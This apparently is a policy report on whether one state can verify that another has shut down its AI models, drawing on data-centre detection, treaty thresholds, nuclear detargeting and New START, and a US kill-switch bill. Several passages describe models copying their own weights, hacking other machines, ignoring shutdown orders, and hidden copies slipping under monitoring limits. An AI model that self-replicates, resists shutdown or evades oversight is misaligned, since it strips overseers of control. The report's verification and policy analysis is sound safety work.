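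Copies of a model also share its faults, so if an oddly worded order or a hidden trigger makes one copy ignore a shutdown, it will probably do the same to every other copy that receives it.

| Where the copy runs | Model-level claim | Infrastructure-level claim |
|---|---|---|
| Another declared site | Survives, if the weights, instructions and software are the same | Survives, if staff use the cutoffs at all declared sites together |
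| A site abroad | Survives on the same conditions | Survives only if a foreign operator or government cooperates |
| An undeclared site | May be true, but the inspecting state cannot check it | May be true, but the inspecting state cannot check it |
| Anywhere, from published or stolen weights | Fails, because anyone can alter the copy | Fails |

Both claims can survive failover to another declared site. The main risk is that work can move from site to site if the host state shuts them down one after another instead of all at once. Inspectors should also check that the backup site uses the current instructions, since a site that normally sits idle could easily have an old version.

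Commercial services already send work across borders. *Dissecting the Carbon-SLO Tension in Geo-Distributed LLM Serving* (2026) cites Amazon's announcement in September 2025 that its cloud would offer "global cross-region inference" for one of Anthropic's Claude models. With this feature, a data centre in one part of the world can answer a request made in another.

Chinese companies also rent a lot of computing power abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their models, and that Tencent signed a $1.2 billion contract to use 15,000 B200s through a cloud company in Japan. At eight chips per copy, those B200s could hold 1,875 copies of the trillion-parameter model. Such rentals are legal under US law, and many run for five to seven years. A Chinese official who promised to stop a model could not simply order the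 power cut to servers in Japan.

Foreign sites can make it easier for a rival to stop a model, though. Weijers, Veld and Baker found that American companies operate 48% of 775 data center projects outside the United States, weighted by investment. They regard these operators as a way for Washington to enforce rules abroad. If the United States were the inspecting state, it might find a Chinese model easier to stop in an American-run data center in Malaysia than in a Chinese data center. But China could then truthfully claim only that others can stop its model.

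The same dependence would worry Washington when its own models run abroad. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that some of the United States' most important strategic assets could end up in a volatile region, with local risks that ordinary commercial planning overlooks. A government hosting a foreign model could delay a shutdown or cause one that nobody else wants.

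If a copy of the model runs at an undeclared site, the effect on the two claims depends on whether the host state knows about it. A state that runs the site itself may be able to stop the copy at any time, and the model may well accept the order. Both claims would then be true, but the rival could confirm neither, because it cannot check the weights or watch the breaker in a building it has not found. If a company or the model itself put the copy there without the government's knowledge, the infrastructure-level claim is false, even though the host state may sincerely believe it.

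Neither claim holds once a model's weights have been published or stolen, because people who have them can retrain the model to ignore stop orders, and no state controls all the machines that might run it. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using weights that developers have released, and their draft treaty is meant only to prevent large modifications.

A rival can run as many shutdown tests as it likes on a published model without telling the developer, which would avoid some of the problems with supervised tests. But the results would apply only to the published version, and the host state may be using a different one.

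### How much hardware a state could hide

Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which located data centers holding about 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips and traced 15.7 million chips to their corporate owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would trace many of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. If those were all H100s, they could hold 62,500 copies of the trillion-parameter model. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Neither figure is an estimate of the chips in secret data centers, since untraced or smuggled chips may be doing ordinary commercial work.

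Data centers quickly become harder to find as they get smaller. One with 10,000 chips fits in about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling equipment. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a tower on a building that small stands out. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a program that searches satellite images for data centers. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. They acknowledge that their 10,000-chip limit rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

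The table combines their description of what outsiders could notice with the timetable for bringing clusters under monitoring in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. The number of copies is based on 16 H100s per copy.

| H100-equivalents at the site | Copies it could hold | Power | What outsiders could notice | Monitoring deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6,250 | 100 MW | Large power lines, heat and buildings | Day 1 |
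| 10,000 | 625 | 10 MW | Unusually large cooling equipment | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 62 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Day 10 |
| 100 | 6 | 100 kW | Little, since it fits in a 12-metre container | Day 100 |
| 16 | 1 | 16 kW | Almost nothing | Year 2, if above 16 |

The estimates of what outsiders could notice assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state does try to hide its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret ones with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the larger ones would be hard to conceal.

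*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers an extreme example, a secret seabed site with computing equal to 100,000 H100s. The site might be completely hidden once it was running, but satellites would have a better chance of spotting its construction or maintenance if they watched shipyards and cable-laying ships. It would make sense only for an operator that cared more about secrecy than cost. A state that only wants a few copies of its AI to survive a shutdown could put two servers in an office it already owns.

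#### The MIRI treaty threshold and a single copy

The draft treaty covers clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents. One copy of the trillion-parameter model running on two H100 servers uses exactly 16, so it would narrowly avoid monitoring. The draft lists three such servers in one building as an example of a covered cluster.

Scher and colleagues chose the limit of 16 H100s with training in mind. A training run on that many chips would take about a week to reach the size that must be reported under the treaty, and two years to reach the size it bans. Few individuals own 16 H100s, and a lower limit would be harder to enforce. They suggest that the treaty's technical body might reduce the limit to eight, but a compressed copy of the trillion-parameter model could still fit on eight chips.

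H100-equivalents are also a poor measure of whether a site can hold a copy, because they measure how fast a chip calculates, while holding a model depends on memory. Nvidia's H20, designed for sale in China, has 96 gigabytes of memory but counts as only about 0.15 of an H100 under the draft's formula. A dozen H20s could hold the trillion-parameter model and count as fewer than two H100-equivalents. A rule designed to find surviving copies would need to count memory as well as speed.

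This is consistent with the treaty drafters' aim of letting people keep running existing models while trying to stop anyone from training much stronger ones. Scher and colleagues say that if someone had already trained a model dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, governments would also have to control inference, which would take more intrusive measures. Baker and colleagues designed their six layers of verification for activity that uses thousands of chips for months, and treat the search for hidden sites as a separate task.

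Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than look for secret buildings, because only a few companies make advanced chips. Tracking is a good way to limit future secret sites, but it is less effective against chips that have already gone missing, and running a backup copy of a model takes very few chips.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that a state is highly unlikely to keep a secret training run hidden by spreading it over many small sites, partly because inspectors who find one site may be able to trace its connections to the others. That reasoning applies much less to backup copies, because a complete copy sitting idle doesn't need to communicate with anything, whereas sites training a model together must keep exchanging data.

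### Models that copy themselves

So far, a person has decided where each copy goes. Several research groups have tested whether a model can copy itself without a person choosing the destination.

*SOCK* (2025) tested eight models on a set of copying tasks and found success in 65% of the combinations of model and task. The tasks range from copying a file on the same machine to starting a working copy on a neighbouring machine, so the average is weak evidence of how well the models do the harder tasks. The models' overall scores were between 7.6 and 52.8.

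*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested 21 models in more realistic jobs. In one, an agent managed a service with a changing workload and could cope by starting more copies of itself. Two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, never did so. Qwen-2.5-72B went beyond three copies in every run. Llama-3.1-405B made copies in 80% of runs and went beyond three in 40%. Because copying helped the models do the job, this is evidence of ability and poor restraint, but only weak evidence that they were trying to escape shutdown.

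The most worrying result is in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), where models broke into other machines, copied their own weights there and got the copies running. The paper also tests whether a copy could repeat the process on another machine. Earlier studies had shown the hacking and the copying separately.

All these tests took place in controlled environments, and a model can copy only weights that it can reach. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside one well-secured data center and monitoring it closely. Size also gives some protection, because a trillion-parameter model needs 13 H100s, or equivalent memory, wherever it is copied. That rules out most machines, including ordinary office computers, but many companies and universities own the few AI servers needed to run it.

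Colgan and colleagues warn that some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device. This may be true of an agent's program, which can be small, while the model it uses stays in a data center. Cutting off the data center would then stop every agent that depends on it, wherever their programs are. It would not stop an agent that had also moved the model's weights, or one that could switch to another company's model.

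If an AI can copy itself, a host state's honest declaration to an inspecting state may be incomplete. The host could list every site it knows of, open the breakers at all of them and still be wrong about whether its AI had stopped.

### Whether stopping most copies is enough

People who doubt the value of cutoffs can make a strong case from these numbers. Colgan and colleagues point out that the sites able to run a model are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those able to train one. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if inspectors cannot find hidden sites, they will monitor only the hardware that states choose to show. One surviving copy could also start thousands more once it had access to enough chips.

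The case for cutoffs starts from the fact that one copy can do much less than thousands. Suppose a state has 100,000 declared H100s and 1,000 hidden ones, all running the trillion-parameter model. Cutting power to the declared sites would reduce the number of copies from about 6,312 to 62, a cut of 99%. If the remaining copies could double in number every week, they would need almost seven weeks to recover, which would give investigators time to look for them. If they could double every day, they would recover in almost seven days.

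How much harm a 99% cut prevents depends on how harm grows with the number of copies. A simple way to express this is:

share of harm remaining = (share of copies remaining)^a

Suppose a cutoff stops 99% of an AI's copies, and harm scales with the number of copies raised to the power a. If a is 1, harm is proportional to the number of copies, so 1% of it remains. If a is 0.5, about 10% remains. If a is 0, one copy can do as much harm as thousands, so the cutoff doesn't reduce harm unless it stops every copy. Nobody has measured a, and it probably differs between tasks. Attacking thousands of companies at once takes many copies, while leaking one secret or giving one bad order to a weapon takes only one.

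The answer also depends on what the inspecting state fears. If it worries that the host will cheat to gain a military or economic advantage, a few dozen hidden copies are a small problem compared with the thousands that stopped. If it fears an out-of-control system that is trying to spread, those few dozen are the main danger. The host could address the first concern with a more modest claim, such as "we can stop 99% of our computing". Inspectors could check the declared computing, but they would still need to estimate the hidden computing to know whether 99% was right.

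The published evidence better supports the doubters on whether a rival can confirm a complete stop, because no method in these studies reliably finds a site with a single copy. It does not support their stronger conclusion that a partial stop is worthless. Three kinds of evidence would help to settle that:

- Experiments could give the same task to 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 copies of a model in a sealed test network and measure how much damage each group does.
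- Tests of self-copying could use models of realistic size against well-defended machines, and report how long a copy takes to establish itself as well as whether it succeeds.
- A state could hide clusters of known size on its own territory and ask its intelligence agencies to find them without help.

A rival would learn the results of that last exercise only if the state chose to share them, and most states would prefer to keep their agencies' blind spots secret. The results would also go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If dangerous models also become smaller, the 16-chip copy will need fewer chips, and a search that finds it this year may miss it next year.

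## What states have accepted, demanded and refused

No published method would let a rival confirm that every copy of a host state's AI has stopped. States have made agreements under similar uncertainty, and two nuclear examples roughly match the two claims, one about how software is set and one about objects that inspectors can count.

### A promise to stop aiming missiles

On 14 January 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that by 30 May the United States and Russia would stop aiming their strategic nuclear missiles at any country. *Mutual Detargeting*, a page from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes the sentence from their declaration.

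A missile's computer can store several targets, and the United States had routinely kept its missiles set to targets from its real war plans. The White House (1994) announced that three of the four American missile types would hold no targeting information. The computers in the fourth, the older Minuteman III, needed a constant reference for alignment, so the Air Force would set them to points in the ocean. The White House gave no details of Russia's changes, saying only that Russia "has told the United States that their detargeting measures are comparable".

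The day after the deadline, a Pentagon spokeswoman said that nobody could "actively verify" the change and that the missiles could be retargeted "fairly quickly", according to a Defense Department briefing summary (1994). Retargeting takes seconds to minutes, according to FAS. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the commander of Russia's missile forces told a television interviewer much the same.

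An inspecting state is in a similar position when a rival makes a promise about how its model will behave. The promise concerns a software setting inside a secret system, and the host can change the setting back before anyone notices.

Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command at the Brookings Institution, argued that a Russian missile launched by accident would automatically revert to its previous target, according to the Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge* (1997). If he was right, Russia could have kept its pledge in good faith and still lost the main safety benefit of detargeting. A host state could be similarly mistaken about a model that accepts shutdown in tests but defaults to different behaviour in an emergency.

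States accepted detargeting anyway, because it required almost nothing of them and signalled better relations. Supporters also argued that a missile launched by accident would miss its old target. China and Russia made a similar pledge to each other in 1994, and the United States and China followed in June 1998, according to the White House's *Achievements of U.S.-China Summit* (1998). Diamond's *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda* reports that China had earlier insisted on a US promise never to use nuclear weapons first, but dropped the condition without getting the promise. Clinton overstated the agreement's effect when he claimed that it "would completely eliminate" the prospect of an accidental launch, since detargeting affects where a missile lands and does not prevent its launch.

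In May 1997 Yeltsin announced that Russia would remove the warheads from missiles aimed at NATO countries. His aides quickly corrected him, saying Russia would only stop aiming the missiles. Removing the warheads would have been a stronger promise, because it takes time and leaves something for inspectors to count.

### Counting warheads

The START treaties limited objects. New START, which took effect in 2011, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes how the two sides checked the warhead count:

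1. Each side gave the other a list of how many warheads sat on each missile.
2. Inspectors arrived at a base on short notice and chose one missile.
3. The host could put covers over the warheads to hide their design, but the inspectors had to be able to see how many there were.

Each side could carry out ten inspections of this type a year, plus eight at sites that held only non-deployed weapons. The earlier START I treaty had allowed 28, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that one of the new base inspections collected information that had previously taken two inspections. Every missile and bomber carried a unique identifier. Russia also had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory at Votkinsk, which made the missile easier for American satellites to track.

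Inspections of a declared data center, with their registers of serial numbers, random checks and covered equipment, would follow much the same pattern.

The treaty also counted each bomber as one warhead, although it could carry 16 to 20, because bombers normally had no nuclear weapons on board for inspectors to count. It banned converting missile-defence silos to hold long-range missiles, which made it unnecessary to inspect those silos. A shutdown agreement could similarly count any site with enough chip memory to hold the model as having a copy, whatever the host said was running there, and ban batteries between the inspected breaker and the chips.

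The comparison with nuclear weapons fails because a model's weights can be copied. A state needs nuclear material and a factory to build another warhead, and if it moves an existing one to a secret base, that warhead will be missing from the old base. Copying weights leaves the original in place, and the two servers that may be enough to run the copy are far easier to hide than a missile.

Small violations also matter more for AI than for nuclear arms. If a state has put extra warheads on a share p of its missiles, inspectors who check ten missiles at random in a year will find at least one violation with probability 1 − (1 − p)^10. That is 65% if a tenth of the missiles are overloaded and about 10% if one in a hundred is. Arms controllers could tolerate those odds because a few extra warheads among 1,550 make little military difference, but even one surviving copy of an AI that is trying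 to spread matters.

New START also shows how inspections can end. In August 2022 Russia closed its sites to American inspectors. According to *FACTBOX* (2026), from the Russian state news agency TASS, Russia's official reason was that Western sanctions had disrupted flights, visas and payments, so Russian inspectors could not work in the United States while Americans could work in Russia. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023 but kept saying it would respect the limits.

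According to the State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025), the United States could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the 1,550-warhead limit during 2024, partly because Russia's last declared figure was close to the limit. If it had been far below, American officials might have been able to judge compliance without inspections. A promise to stop an AI completely allows no such margin, because the limit on running copies is zero. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, after the United States did not respond to a Russian proposal that both sides keep to the central limits for another year.

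### The Seoul pledge

Governments and AI companies have so far promised much less than this. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed an agreement that the press called a kill switch. *Tech companies have agreed to an AI 'kill switch'* (Sloan, 2024) quotes a different kind of promise, that in extreme cases the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds.

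A company could honour this pledge without having any means of stopping a model already in use, and without training the model to accept shutdown. The pledge had no legal force and did not define the thresholds. A foreign government could see whether a company had released a model but could not tell whether the company should have held it back.

### China's complaint about Nvidia's H20

The clearest demand any government has made about AI cutoffs was that there be none. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, its chip for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for exported chips to report their location, and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. It asked Nvidia to explain and to provide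 supporting documents.

Nvidia denied that its chips contained anything that would let someone control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a post that chips should never contain kill switches, because hackers and hostile governments would try to use the switches.

The regulator published no technical evidence with its summons, and Nvidia's denial could not settle the question either. To prove that a chip has no hidden switch, its maker would have to show that none of its billions of transistors serves that purpose. An inspecting state faces the same kind of problem if it wants proof that no hidden copy of a model exists.

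Beijing objected to a cutoff that Washington might control, which does not show that China opposes cutoffs in general. But the dispute would make a shared licensing scheme harder to negotiate, because the chips would have to contain a feature much like the one Chinese officials accused Nvidia of hiding. China might accept such a feature more readily in chips it designed itself, though Washington would then trust the feature less.

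### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

The US and Chinese governments first held high-level talks on AI's dangers in 2023, near San Francisco. Their next talks, in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. According to the Los Angeles Times, four people who were there recalled that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the paper that Chinese officials naturally see an American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

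In November 2024 the United States and China agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Like detargeting, this was a promise about software inside secret military systems, and outsiders have no obvious way to check it.

Interest revived in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals. In September the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, though the summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he wanted to use the dialogue to exchange methods for evaluating advanced models before release, preserve human control and create a direct line for reporting serious incidents. He did not say whether the line was working yet, VOA reported. The Shenzhen meeting, with its unwritten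 understanding about humans in military decisions, followed nine days later.

The channel is for messages and does not commit either state to having a cutoff, but it could still matter in an emergency. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how one government would assure the other that an intrusion by its AI agents was not a deliberate attack.

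The better a state shows that it controls its agents, the harder it is to convince a victim that they acted on their own. Suppose American agents get into a Chinese power company's network, and Washington uses the channel to announce that they will stop at 14:00. If they stop on time, Beijing has unusually good evidence that Washington can stop them, because it can watch the intrusion end on Chinese machines. That is much stronger evidence than an attack that fades for unknown reasons, as the one on Hugging Face did. But Beijing would see the same thing if Washington had directed the attack from the start.

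Experts who spoke to VOA expected the channel to cover a narrow set of events. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an AI agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country could trigger a notice. He said each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chan also told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

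Triolo's first condition is a practical obstacle. The leading American proposal would give companies 15 days to report an incident to their own government, but the attack on Hugging Face lasted only three days. If Beijing had been the victim, it might have known about the attack well before the American officials it would have contacted.

### The American kill switch bill

That proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

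The bill would cover AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing at American cloud prices. It would apply only to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules within 90 days of enactment.

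The government could order a company to act in an emergency:

1. The Secretary of Homeland Security consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determines that a "covered incident" has occurred.
2. The Secretary orders a proportionate response, anything from suspending one account to a complete shutdown.
3. The company acts as soon as practicable. It also preserves the weights and records, warns users where it can, and confirms to the Secretary that it has carried out the order.
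4. The department checks this through an audit, the system's own data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review.
5. The company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the department does not answer within five days, the company has lost. It can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

Covered incidents include a system interfering with a lawful order to shut down, hiding its actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or killing at least ten people or doing at least $100 million of damage through unintended conduct. A "loss-of-control scenario", such as a system gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, also counts. An order could therefore be issued before anyone was hurt.

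The bill requires a means of cutoff but does not require models to accept shutdown. It mentions resistance only as a possible event that would justify an order. This is sensible, since a cutoff is easier to test than a model's behaviour. But the bill does not specify where the cutoff should be, so a company might meet the requirement with software controls alone, without cutting power.

Several provisions would worry an inspecting state. Companies could respond to some incidents by moving dependent work to a backup system or an earlier version of the same AI. This protects hospitals and utilities, but a company could comply fully while a closely related model kept running. Companies would have 30 days after discovering a technical defect to fix it without violating the law, so a broken switch could go unrepaired for weeks. Companies must also preserve the weights, so any shutdown would be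 easy to reverse.

Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the higher rate, a company at the revenue threshold would owe a year's income from the model after 25 days. A company earning $50 billion a year would owe $7.3 billion for defying the order for a year, less than 15% of that income, although the government could also take it to court.

The bill has large gaps. It would not cover a model that the armed forces built and ran for themselves, since they would not be selling access to it. Its covered incidents also exclude events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, the Hugging Face attack began in an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model, so the bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. The June order against Fable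 5 would also have been hard to issue under the bill, because bypassing a model's safeguards is not in itself a covered incident.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it to pass before the current Congress ends. House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-ranking post, starting in January.

### Other rules a state could point to

Two years earlier, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". This covered training, the model and any modified versions, but only those that the developer controlled. The limit was realistic, because a developer cannot stop a copy on somebody else's machine. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing in part that the smaller models it left out might prove just as dangerous.

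China's official language on stopping AI is general. In 2021, a government-appointed expert committee issued ethical norms that give people the right to suspend an AI system's operation at any time. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which it addressed to other governments, calls for AI to remain under human control. Neither text specifies how to stop a system or gives foreign governments a way to check that it can be stopped. An official could cite both texts to claim either that a model will obey a stop order or that a breaker can cut its power, since each would satisfy them.

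The British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026, according to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026). The argument in the article's title is that the systems to worry about will come from the United States. A British switch would do little to stop a model running in Virginia. Britain therefore has a strong interest in whether the American switch works, which puts it in the position of an inspecting state, even though the United States is an ally.

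| Commitment or rule | Status | What it requires | What a foreign state could observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul company pledge, 2024 | Voluntary | Neither a model property nor a cutoff | Releases, but not decisions to hold a model back |
| US–China nuclear command agreement, 2024 | Political promise | A limit on where states use AI | Almost nothing |
| US–China incident channel, 2026 | Agreed in September | Messages about incidents | Whatever the other side chooses to report |
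| Chinese ethical norms, 2021 | Guidance | The ability to stop, by any means | The text |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | A cutoff for copies the developer controls | Withdrawal of a public service |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In committee | A cutoff, by means the company chooses | Withdrawal of a public service |

The American bill goes furthest towards verification, but only for American officials. It would exempt companies' confidential filings from freedom of information requests, so a foreign government would have to rely on the department's assurance that a company had complied. The bill does not provide for sharing audit results with other governments or letting foreign observers watch a drill. Washington could still choose to do either, and either would be more informative than anything now available.

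### Who wants a switch and who fears one

In *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), from his office, Ted Lieu says it is "imperative" that AI systems have a kill switch and that the federal government have clear authority to use it. OpenAI's slow response in July and the government's reliance on Anthropic's willingness to obey in June both support his case for a clear procedure. A law would at least settle in advance who decides and what the company must be able to do.

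There are also strong arguments against giving a government this power. Under the bill, the same department would determine that an incident had occurred, choose the response and hear the first appeal. The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario broadly enough to include a model that pursues any goal its developer did not intend, which could describe an ordinary malfunction. A hostile administration might use the power to punish a company it disliked, and the company would be offline while it appealed. The bill limits this risk by requiring a proportionate response and a report to Congress and by providing for court review, but the report has no deadline and the court might take months. An independent body could decide whether an incident had occurred, but the response would be slower.

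A separate objection is that a rival could gain control of a shutdown mechanism. The bill largely avoids this problem. The government would issue orders and the company would carry them out, so there need be no official device that a foreign intelligence service could steal and use to stop American AI. A foreign service could still do so by breaking into the company's own controls.

Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to accept a cutoff that the other can operate. Nvidia, in its denial, and China, in its complaint, both treated such a device as a threat, and Sullivan's account suggests that Chinese officials distrust even milder limits. In May 2026 Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that there was "almost no support" among US policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI, because many saw AI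 as a race that only one country could win.

These positions are compatible with a cutoff that the host operates and the rival can examine. The H20 dispute suggests a subject for a first joint inspection. China wants to know that American chips contain no foreign-controlled switch, and an American inspector of a Chinese site would want to know that its breaker or licensing system had no secret bypass. Engineers from both countries could together take apart a few randomly chosen chips and power panels to look for hidden switches and bypasses.
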